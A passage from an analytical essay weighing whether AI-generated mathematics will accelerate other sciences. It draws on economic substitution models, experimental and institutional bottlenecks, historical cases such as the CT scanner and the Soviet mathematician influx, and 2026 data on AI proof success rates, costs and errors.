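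This formula has an elasticity of one half. A formula with easy substitution, and an elasticity of 2, is

```
output = (0.1√M + 0.9√E)²
```

Now M = 10,000 gives an output of (10 + 0.9)², or about 119. The table compares these two cases with an intermediate one, where the elasticity is 1 and output is M to the power 0.1 times E to the power 0.9. Experiments, E, stay at 1 throughout.

| Mathematics (M) | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
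|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 2.51 | 119 |
| Unlimited | 1.11 | No limit | No limit |

The formulas give almost the same result when mathematics becomes twice as plentiful (top row), but when it becomes 10,000 times as plentiful, the result depends almost entirely on which formula is right. Economists therefore can't learn much about the effects of an enormous increase from periods when mathematics became slightly more plentiful.

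The figure of 119 depends on the strong assumption that mathematics can fully replace experiments. In the easy-substitution formula, a laboratory that does no experiments would still produce 100 times its original output, given enough mathematics. With an elasticity of one half, it would produce nothing. Easy substitution is a reasonable description of predicting eclipses, where astronomers trust the equations and don't need to wait for the eclipse, but a poor one of finding out whether a new drug damages the liver.

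Mathematics can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. If unlimited mathematics also halves that number, the project takes four and a half months and output reaches about 2.22. Halving the experiments with no other improvement in mathematics would raise output to 1.82. A single result that saves experiments can therefore raise output more than unlimited mathematics that leaves the number of experiments unchanged.

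Robert Dorfman found one such result in 1943, while studying how to test American army recruits for syphilis. Instead of testing every blood sample, he proposed mixing several together, testing the mixture, and testing the individual samples only if the mixture was positive. If 1% of people are infected and each pool contains ten samples, 100 people need about 20 tests on average. The mathematics is elementary, but it is valuable because it replaces about four-fifths of the laboratory tests.

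In practice a laboratory would spend the money it saved, so Benjamin Jones's model lets researchers move their budget to whatever is now scarce. With mathematics at 10% of spending, his formula raises the ceiling on the speedup from 1.11 times to 1.23 times. His own examples concern AI and machines in general. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labor. If all of those became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If only half of them did, it would go 1.44 times as fast.

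The maximum speedup rises quickly as AI takes over more kinds of work. In the same model, infinitely capable machines that did a quarter of what human researchers now do could speed up progress at most fourfold. If they did 90%, the maximum would be 225-fold. Jones therefore expects very different results across fields. Pure mathematics and software design could accelerate enormously because they consist almost entirely of thinking, whereas drug development and particle physics might accelerate only modestly.

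The same arithmetic also supports investing in mathematics. Suppose robots make the laboratory's experiments ten times faster. A project now takes 1.9 months, and the one month of mathematics is more than half of it. Doing the mathematics instantly would more than double output. In weak-link models, the importance of mathematics depends on how fast the other parts of research are.

### Experiments, patients and harvests

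Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, doubt that experiments will get much faster unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. They argue that as AI drives the cost of a new hypothesis toward zero, the cost of physically testing it will stay about the same, so the backlog will move to the laboratory. Their caution carries some weight because they work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in AI for science.

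In materials science, computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to make and measure the crystals, sometimes from scarce ingredients. In medicine, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug. Better AI could also make volunteers for clinical trials harder to find if it identifies treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, since each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

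Some research is slow regardless of funding. A trial of a treatment for a chronic disease has to follow patients for years, because the harm or benefit may take that long to appear. A plant breeder testing whether a crop survives drought must grow it in several climates for at least one season. More mathematics might help the breeder choose which seeds to plant, but it won't shorten the growing season.

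Tomašev and colleagues think mining existing data helps AI scientists choose what to test but rarely settles the question without an experiment. For example, medical records might show that patients who took a drug recovered more often. This could be because the drug works or because doctors gave it mainly to healthier patients, and the records can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

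Mathematics largely escapes this bottleneck because proof assistants can check proofs quickly, and Tomašev and colleagues expect formal fields to speed up first. But computing power still costs money. They note that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took a large team of AI agents running on the most advanced models. If AI advanced so fast in mathematics because it could test its answers in seconds, its success there is weak evidence of how fast it will advance in sciences where a test takes a year.

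### Grants, regulators and colleagues

Other delays come from the way people organize research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI's capabilities, although they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

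Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* puts the time to get a grant in biomedical research at 12 to 18 months. If the ten-month project above also required a 15-month wait for a grant, which automating mathematics would not shorten, reducing the time spent on mathematics to zero would cut the total from 25 months to 24, a gain of about 4%. Halving the time spent on experiments as well would raise output by 28%. Without the wait, the same changes would more than double output. Real laboratories work on other things while they wait, so this calculation overstates its effect.

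Companies seem to have a similar problem. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), executives describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, without any company-wide boom. The small teams intrude on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments, which causes infighting and leaves companies unsure how to coordinate everyone. These are anecdotes from companies that adopted AI eagerly, and the multiples are probably too high, but a weak-link model would predict this pattern.

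Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often identify a bottleneck and then stop thinking. For example, someone predicts that AI will cure most diseases, someone else replies that clinical trials take years, and the conversation ends. They would rather ask what prevents computer-based drug testing and how regulators might change. That seems right, because people set grant procedures and trial rules, unlike the length of a growing season. However, their essay announces a new research organization and offers a plan for studying these questions more than evidence about the answers.

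### Making the physical stage smaller

The best reply to the pessimists is that simulations can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a chemist has 100 candidate molecules, of which one works. If a simulation correctly discards 80 of the failures, the chemist has only 20 left to test, a fivefold saving. If the simulation also discards the working molecule 30% of the time, the expected gain falls to about three and a half times, still far more than the 11% from unlimited mathematics alone.

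Choosing experiments better can save even more. If a biologist has 1,000 competing hypotheses and tests them one at a time, she may need 999 experiments. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough. Real experiments are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but machines have worked on this principle for years. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot he helped build to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. A later robot, Eve, used a similar loop to search for drugs, and its approach led to today's self-driving laboratories.

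Physical work can also get cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and they see promise in automated laboratories that AI systems could use almost like software.

They object to treating simulations as replacements for experiments. Many simulations are crude approximations, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in them. An agent that searches for the strongest material in a simulator may find one that seems strong only because the simulator left something out. A proof that the simulator solves its equations accurately wouldn't reveal the omission.

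Mathematics can replace some experiments, mostly where scientists already trust their equations. In those fields, a new algorithm might let engineers simulate tests that used to require building and breaking something. In much of biology, scientists often still need a measurement to work out which equations to use. Better experimental design helps in both cases, but it doesn't always require difficult mathematics, as Dorfman's pooling shows.

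### Numbers that nobody has measured

The worked example assumes a 10% share for mathematics, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. With the same elasticity of one half, unlimited mathematics would double output in a field where mathematics takes half of researchers' time, and raise it tenfold in one where it takes 90%. Historical estimates of what mathematics has contributed, and scientists' reports of what slows them down, can help narrow the plausible range for this share in particular fields.

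The elasticity is harder to estimate. The closest estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Jones reports that contributions to research were hard to substitute in every field, and that the typical field had an elasticity of about one half, the same as in the pessimistic formula. But the study compared people on research teams, and its finding that a brilliant colleague can't fully make up for a weak one doesn't settle whether a theorem can make up for a missing experiment. Jones and Tonetti cite another estimate, of 0.4 to 0.5, for capital and labor in the American economy, which is even less directly relevant.

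Even a good estimate would describe only how scientists do research now, because the formulas assume a fixed list of stages with fixed weights. The theory of general-purpose technologies is mostly about inventions that change the list. A factory manager in 1890 who correctly calculated the savings from replacing one steam engine with one motor would still have missed most of the benefit. The formulas also treat M as a single quantity, but M can grow much more slowly than the number of proofs because most theorems have no users.

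A trial could measure more directly how far mathematics can replace experiments. A funder could give some laboratories in a field, but not comparable ones, free access to a system that proves theorems and designs algorithms on request, then count how many experiments each group needs per finding. If the group with access needed far fewer, mathematics would be replacing experiments in that field. If both groups needed about the same number, the extra mathematics could save only the time researchers used to spend on mathematics.

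## How mathematics has reached other sciences and industry in the past

Most of the mathematics that other fields now use reached them indirectly, often decades late. Algorithms have been the main exception, because people can use them without following the proofs. This history is the best available evidence on whether other fields need new mathematics and whether it reaches them. It includes something close to an experiment, the influx of Soviet mathematics into the West after 1991.

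### From theorem to patent

Citations give one measure of how far mathematics is from industry. In "The Dual Frontier", published in *Science* in 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from patenting. If a patent cites an engineer's paper on wireless signals, which cites a paper on error-correcting codes, which cites a theorem about finite fields, the theorem is three steps away.

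Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while nanotechnology, materials science and computer science were among the nearest.

These citation chains are weaker evidence of usefulness than they seem. If ten later papers cite each paper, more than a thousand papers lie within three steps of any theorem, and a patent can complete the chain by citing just one of them, even if the inventor never needed the theorem. But citations also miss the mathematics that people use most. People who use calculus rarely cite Newton, so the measure makes old, familiar mathematics look further from applications than it is.

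Estimates of the delay depend heavily on how far back the researcher looks. In 1991 the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 76 American firms about new products that had depended on academic research, and found an average lag of about seven years. But he counted only research from the previous 15 years, so he could not have found longer lags. In 1990 James Adams had compared the growth of academic literature with productivity in American manufacturing, and estimated a lag of roughly 20 years. Neither figure is for mathematics alone. Mathematics usually reaches products through other sciences, so its lag is probably longer.

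### Radon's formula and the CT scanner

In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its totals along straight lines. A CT scanner does this with X-rays. Each beam weakens according to the total density of the tissue along its path, and a computer reconstructs a picture of the inside of the body from thousands of these totals.

Suppose, for example, that the numbers in a square of four cells add up to 5 in the top row, 9 in the bottom row and 7 in each column. Several sets of numbers fit these totals, including 1 and 4 above 6 and 3, and 2 and 3 above 5 and 4. But if a diagonal beam shows that the top-left and bottom-right cells add up to 4, only the first set fits. Radon's formula solves the same problem for a continuous object, given the totals along every line.

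The physicist Allan Cormack came across the problem in 1956 while working part-time at a hospital in Cape Town, where doctors planned radiation treatment as if the body were equally dense throughout. He looked for an existing solution, found none, and worked out his own, which he published in 1963 and 1964 to almost no response. By then, Ronald Bracewell had solved a version for radio astronomy, and a group in Kiev had published a solution for X-rays in Russian in 1958.

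Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, started on the same problem in 1967 without knowing of Cormack's work. His first laboratory scan took nine days to collect 28,000 measurements, and a large computer needed two and a half hours to turn them into an image. In October 1971 a London hospital scanned its first patient, 54 years after Radon's paper. Cormack learned of that paper only in the early 1970s. He and Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979.

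Neither inventor of the scanner used Radon's 1917 result, so the scanner would probably have arrived at about the same time without it. Hounsfield needed a fast computer and a good detector, and neither was delayed by a missing theorem. This weakens the usual argument that the story supports pure research because nobody in 1917 could have foreseen the scanner. Radon's mathematics became more useful afterward, when engineers wanted quicker and sharper reconstructions.

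The case does suggest that AI could help scientists by finding existing results. At least three groups spent time solving a problem that Radon had already solved and published in a journal they had no reason to read. A system that matched Cormack's question to Radon's formula would have saved him a good deal of work without proving anything new.

### Why algorithms travel fastest

To use a theorem, a chemist or engineer has to hear about it, see that it applies, and work out what follows. They can use an algorithm without doing most of this. A faster way of solving linear equations takes the same input and gives the same answer as the old one, so a programmer can put it into a library such as LAPACK, and every program that calls the library speeds up. Users can also see the benefit by timing the program, whereas the benefit of a theorem may be hard to identify.

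The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, spread through science and industry after James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements, and theirs takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found the same method in about 1805 while calculating the orbits of asteroids, but few people had enough measurements to need it before electronic computers.

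In 2010 a council of scientific advisers told the US President that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than better chips had. The advisers' data came from a single kind of problem, solving linear equations. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tested the claim on 113 families of algorithms, which they drew from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of different ways to solve one problem, and they compared its progress with that of computer chips.

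About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. For the rest, the improvement depended on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm saves proportionally more on a larger one.

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Typical (median) improvement per year |
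|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

One of the algorithms that improved quickly finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total. Geneticists use it to pick out unusual regions of DNA. The crude method adds up every possible stretch from scratch, while Ulf Grenander's method reuses the previous total each time it makes the stretch one number longer. Sherry and Thompson count that as a millionfold improvement for a list of a million numbers.

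The study counts only exact algorithms and judges each by its worst case. This leaves out a large part of practical progress, because many fields do well with approximate answers, and a method with a bad worst case may be quick on the problems people really have. The study also leaves out constant factors, which can matter a lot. As far as the researchers know, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd method of multiplying matrices, because its theoretical advantage appears only for matrices too large to be practical. However, they checked the constants in 65% of the algorithm families and found that such cases were rare.

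*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at measured performance instead and found gains from algorithms roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The two studies use different methods and cover different problems, but both found that algorithms were a major source of progress in computing. This is the strongest historical support for the modest version of the infrastructure claim.

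The history of algorithms is weaker support for expecting the same pace from AI. Progress comes in rare jumps, averaging 1.44 improvements per algorithm family after the first algorithm, and it has slowed since the 1970s. One possible reason is that some algorithms are already as good as they can be. For instance, no method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items can beat n log n steps in the worst case, and computer scientists have known methods that reach this limit since the 1940s. An AI system might still improve the constant factor, but not the n log n growth rate.

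Some tools began as by-products of pure mathematics. *Applied mathematics has met the machine before* (Dutykh, 2026) gives the example of Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy, who in the 1920s replaced smooth equations with grids to prove that solutions exist. They found a condition that people who simulate air or water still have to respect. If sound travels at 340 meters per second and the grid points are 10 kilometers apart, a simple simulation of sound waves must advance in steps of less than about 29 seconds. With longer steps, small errors grow until they make the answer useless.

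Ideas have also moved from other sciences into mathematics. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a vibrating chain on a computer at Los Alamos, and Dutykh credits that simulation with starting a branch of pure mathematics. He argues that applied mathematicians have always taken their problems from outside mathematics. If so, an AI system that works only on mathematicians' lists of conjectures would miss many of the problems that matter to other fields.

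### Physics compared with biology and economics

In his 1960 essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences, the physicist Eugene Wigner made the classic argument that mathematics is useful far beyond its original purpose. He observed that Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. He was more impressed by quantum mechanics, whose rules Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Werner Heisenberg had built around simple problems such as the hydrogen atom. Physicists later applied the same rules to helium, which the older theory could not handle, and the calculated energy agreed with experiment to within one part in ten million.

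Wigner could not explain why mathematics is so well suited to stating the laws of physics, and called it a gift that physicists neither understand nor deserve. If he was right, a large stock of mathematics is worth having even when nobody knows its uses, because some of it will turn out to describe the physical world.

In 1980, the mathematician Richard Hamming offered a partial explanation for why mathematics works so well in science. He argued that scientists choose their mathematics to suit the problem, as when they invented vectors because ordinary numbers did not work for forces. They also tend to study what mathematics can handle. Wigner partly anticipated this second point when he wrote that physics succeeds by looking for regularities and setting aside complicated starting conditions. Neither point fully explains the success with helium, because physicists had already fixed the rules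 before applying them to it.

The record outside physics is more mixed. Israel Gelfand, a Soviet mathematician who worked on biology for decades, reportedly said that the only thing more unreasonable than the effectiveness of mathematics in physics is its ineffectiveness in biology. One likely reason is that all electrons are identical, so a law that holds for one holds for the rest, whereas two cells in the same tumor can differ in their genes, surroundings and history. A biologist often can't set aside these starting conditions, because they are what she wants to know.

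Mathematics has still helped biology a good deal, but the mathematics was often easy. In 1908 biologists were unsure why a dominant trait doesn't gradually take over a population. The geneticist Reginald Punnett asked G. H. Hardy, a leading pure mathematician. Hardy showed in about a page of school algebra that if mating is random and nothing favors either version of the gene, the proportions stay the same from one generation to the next. As with Dorfman's pooled blood tests, the problem needed someone who could see what to calculate, and a more powerful theorem would not have helped.

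In 2005, Kumaraswamy Velupillai reversed Wigner's title and wrote of the "unreasonable ineffectiveness" of mathematics in economics. He objects that economists rely on theorems that prove something exists without giving a way to compute it. The best-known example is Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1954 proof that, under certain conditions, a set of prices balances supply and demand in every market at once. The proof gives no practical method of finding those prices, and real economies may not meet the conditions.

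Economists have done better when they had a procedure to offer. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as students and colleges, so that no student and college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that the clearinghouse that assigns new American doctors to hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure since the early 1950s. The theory was more useful later, when Roth and others redesigned the clearinghouse and helped set up exchanges for kidney donors.

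Wigner's argument therefore supports the strong version of the infrastructure claim mainly in sciences that already have exact laws. In fields without such laws, additional mathematics has helped when it provided a procedure or cleared up a confusion, and much less when it offered a general theory.

### What national studies of mathematics measure

Several governments and mathematical societies have tried to estimate the economic value of mathematics. Collas collects the main European figures. British studies attribute £208 billion of output and 2.8 million jobs to the mathematical sciences in 2010, and £495 billion and 4.2 million jobs in 2023. A French study using 2019 data estimates that mathematics affects 18% of the country's GDP, up from about 16% in 2012.

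Researchers typically calculate figures like these by deciding which occupations depend on mathematics and adding up their workers' output. An actuary's whole output may count, although much of her work uses centuries-old probability theory. Most of the £495 billion would probably still have been produced in 2023 if mathematicians had stopped proving theorems in 2010.

Economists distinguish between the total value of something and the value of a little more of it. A city would collapse without water, but if its reservoirs are full, another liter is worth almost nothing. The case for AI mathematics depends on the value of additional mathematics, whereas the national studies estimate something like the total value of mathematics. Even that estimate is loose, because the same workers also depend on electricity, law and literacy, and a similar study of any of those could attribute much of the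 same output to it.

The growth in the figures is also a poor guide to whether industry needs new mathematics. British output from mathematics rose about 2.4-fold in 13 years in cash terms, but part of that is inflation, and the two studies may have defined mathematical work differently. Even real growth could mean that more people are using old mathematics, for instance because more firms have taken up data analysis. That would be good evidence that mathematics reaches industry, but it wouldn't show that those firms needed new theorems.

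### The Soviet mathematicians

The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to a natural test of what extra mathematics is worth, because a large amount of it reached the West suddenly and for reasons unrelated to demand. Soviet mathematicians had worked mostly apart from the West for decades. They needed special permission to publish abroad, and censors opened their letters. They also specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

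Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, estimate that just over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They were exceptionally productive, and by the later 1990s they were writing about 12% of American papers in the fields where Soviet work was most concentrated. Borjas and Doran scored about 29,000 American mathematicians on how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet work, then compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. If the new ideas had mainly helped Americans doing similar work, the high scorers' output should have risen relative to that of the low scorers.

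Instead they fell behind. An American whose fields overlapped completely would have written about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, when the average was 6.8. The claim that the influx cut productivity by a third comes from this estimate, but hardly anybody overlapped that much. The overlap score runs up to 1, and the highest among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. Doctoral advisers averaged 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

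The loss was clearer among the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians. From 1992 to 1999 they published about 4,000 papers a year, compared with about 5,000 expected from their earlier records. They were also more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing.

The influx of Soviet mathematicians hardly changed the total number of papers. American mathematicians and Soviet émigrés together published 9,245 papers a year in that period, compared with a forecast of 9,482 without any influx. A second calculation, running to 2008, gives a small gain. Neither difference is statistically significant. The forecasts are rough, since the quarter of mathematicians least exposed to the influx published 39% more than forecast, but they make a large increase in the total unlikely.

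Borjas and Doran think the main reason is that universities did not create many new jobs. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in the departments that train PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the four years after 1990–91. When a department hired an émigré, someone else usually did not get a position. In terms of the weak-link models, mathematical talent became more plentiful while the number of positions stayed nearly fixed.

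AI systems don't apply for professorships, so this effect may not recur. But journal pages and readers' attention are also limited, and competition for them seems to have mattered. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived, and also where mathematicians competed more in international journals. Ten countries are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that a flood of papers can crowd out other work even when the people who wrote them don't emigrate.

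The new ideas did change how mathematicians worked. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) examined papers with no Soviet authors. In fields where the Soviets had been strong, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 after it. In fields where they had been weak, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjustment for other differences, team size grew by an additional 8% in the fields where the Soviets had been strong.

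Their explanation is that there was suddenly more to know, so each person specialized more and needed collaborators. The same effect appeared in Japanese journals. Japan received almost no émigrés, so competition for jobs is an unlikely cause. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, the version published in 2016, also reports the effect outside the United States. AI mathematics could put a similar burden on its readers, unless AI also reads and explains the results.

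Much of the Soviet work was already available in English, because American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but few people read the translations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians' citations to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose to about 40% above the earlier trend, apparently because they could now telephone or visit the people who understood the papers. For example, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that his own colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

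In a similar case in space science, NASA announced in January 1962 that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

In a footnote, Borjas and Doran report how often papers outside mathematics cited mathematical papers. Soviet work received 0.03% of these citations in 1978 and 0.07% in 2007, and they conclude that Soviet mathematics could not plausibly have led to large improvements in other American fields. The true share is probably higher, because they could trace only 16% of Soviet papers in the citation database, compared with 59% of American ones. But even a share five times as high would be well below 1%.

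A count of citations up to 2007 could also miss the most important uses. Nesterov's method, published in Moscow in 1983, became a standard tool for training neural networks only in the 2010s. The influx was tiny compared with what AI can now produce, since the émigrés amounted to about 1% of the American mathematicians in the study. A chemist can also ask an AI system to look for an answer to a question, which was not possible with translated journals.

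## Measured output, cost and error rates of AI mathematics

The best AI systems now solve seven to nine out of ten research problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published, at a cost of about $5 to $210 per correct answer. On open problems they succeed 3% to 9% of the time, and each solution probably costs thousands of dollars, including failed attempts. These results are good evidence for the premise of supply. Reliability varies much more, and depends mainly on whether a proof is written in Lean and whether someone competent has read the statement it proves.

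### The 4,000 problems of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

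The model seems to have had little human help. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

Terence Tao had complained in a lecture that year that "successes are announced and failures are not", a remark Adamczewski and Bloom quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI partly met this objection by giving the number of attempts. The 9% still depends on how the company chose its 4,000 problems, because neglected questions would be easier than famous ones. The list did include famous ones, since the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that one AI-generated ranking places highest.

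OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. The true error rate is probably higher, because few people could have read the rest carefully in four days. The withdrawals also show how one mistake in a shared library of results can invalidate everything that depends on it.

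Lean would have caught the sign error, but Leech and colleagues counted a complete Lean proof for only 42% of the results at first. Xena's figure for the share of papers with checkable code was about 45% in November.

### What one solution costs

The average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive reasoning mode, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

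That is the cost of a successful attempt, and nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. If the failed attempts cost as much on average, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. The failed attempts may have cost more, because a model that has found a proof can stop early.

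The same correction applies to the ten long-open problems that OpenAI's Astra model solved in August. They included the existence of "non-sofic" groups, a central question in group theory, and the difficulty of a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to resist quantum computers). Collas put the cost at $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total of roughly $2,000 for finding all ten solutions, or about $200 each. The model produced the arguments itself, but OpenAI's staff helped turn them into manuscripts and Lean proofs, and the $2,000 doesn't cover that work.

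It also leaves out the problems that Astra failed to solve. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not say how many. A rumor repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians puts the number of problems tried at about 500. If so, and if each attempt cost $200, each solution cost about $10,000 when failed attempts are included.

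Developing a frontier model could plausibly cost $300 million, which would add about $800,000 to the cost of each of the 372 October results if spread over them alone. That would overstate the cost of the next theorem, since companies also sell their models for programming and office work. But AI mathematics is cheap partly because those other customers pay for the models.

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, ran a trial that avoids most of these uncertainties. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions, favoring interesting and difficult ones. Each of five AI models had up to $300 per problem to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without human guidance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the models had no internet access but could use an offline collection of papers. GPT-6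 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. If Astra used its whole budget, each solution cost about $10,000.

The three estimates are rough and concern different problems, but they suggest that solving an open problem of some interest costs thousands of dollars. That is still cheap compared with employing a postdoctoral researcher, who earns that much in a month or two and may spend years on such a problem. Some results cost far more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI used a large swarm of agents in September to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down in finite time.

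Part of the cost of a first solution is finding out which problems are within reach. After OpenAI's August announcement, Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Outsiders can now also find new results with commercially available models. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes one such project, which checked its proofs in Lean.

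### Problems that mathematicians have already solved

A physicist or engineer is more likely to need a lemma that the right specialist could prove in a few weeks than a proof of a famous conjecture. The best test of how well AI can prove such lemmas is First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians. Its problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have solved them but not yet published the solutions, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

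In the informal first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten questions, kept the answers encrypted, and let anyone try. An internal OpenAI model attempted all ten, and experts thought at least five of its proofs were probably right, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*. The experts had first accepted another proof that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in its *First Proof submissions* that its staff picked the best of several attempts for some problems, so it is hard to know how much credit the model deserves.

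For the June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran the systems themselves. They gave each of four systems 24 hours and no human input, then had 30 experts grade the anonymized solutions. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a one-paragraph prompt. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call a model many times, for instance to criticize and revise its own drafts. The ten problems were harder than a random sample would have been, because the organizers had first tried them on several slightly weaker models, none of which solved any.

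In October the organizers repeated the exercise with ten new problems and five systems, and began deducting marks for wrong answers. The table shows the two entrants that took part both times. The costs per correct answer include the money spent on wrong ones.

| System | Correct, June | Cost per correct answer | Correct, October | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best public model | 5 of 10 | $23 | 7 of 10 | $5 |
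| ProofCouncil, a university harness | 7 of 10 | $455 | 9 of 10 | $210 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. The fall in cost is still large enough to be believable, and it fits a wider trend. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year, which is about 2.4-fold over the four months between the rounds. That is close to ProofCouncil's improvement and smaller than that of OpenAI's model.

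The last few problems are still expensive to solve. In October, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and gave two more correct answers than OpenAI's model, which cost $36, so each extra answer cost more than $900. First Proof (2026) reports that the only system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. A group without access to the leading companies' models would therefore have had much worse results, however much it spent.

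### Errors that look like proofs

Seven out of ten is a remarkable score, but users can't depend on such a service unless they can tell which three answers are wrong. The June referees found this difficult. The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that a claim followed from "standard arguments".

One problem, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, concerns weights that add up to 1, each of which counts with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of p for which, in every such set, the weights that count total at least p with probability at least p. Anyone can confirm with a calculator that p = 0.4 fails for three weights of ⅓. At least two must count for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 35.2%, less than the required 40%.

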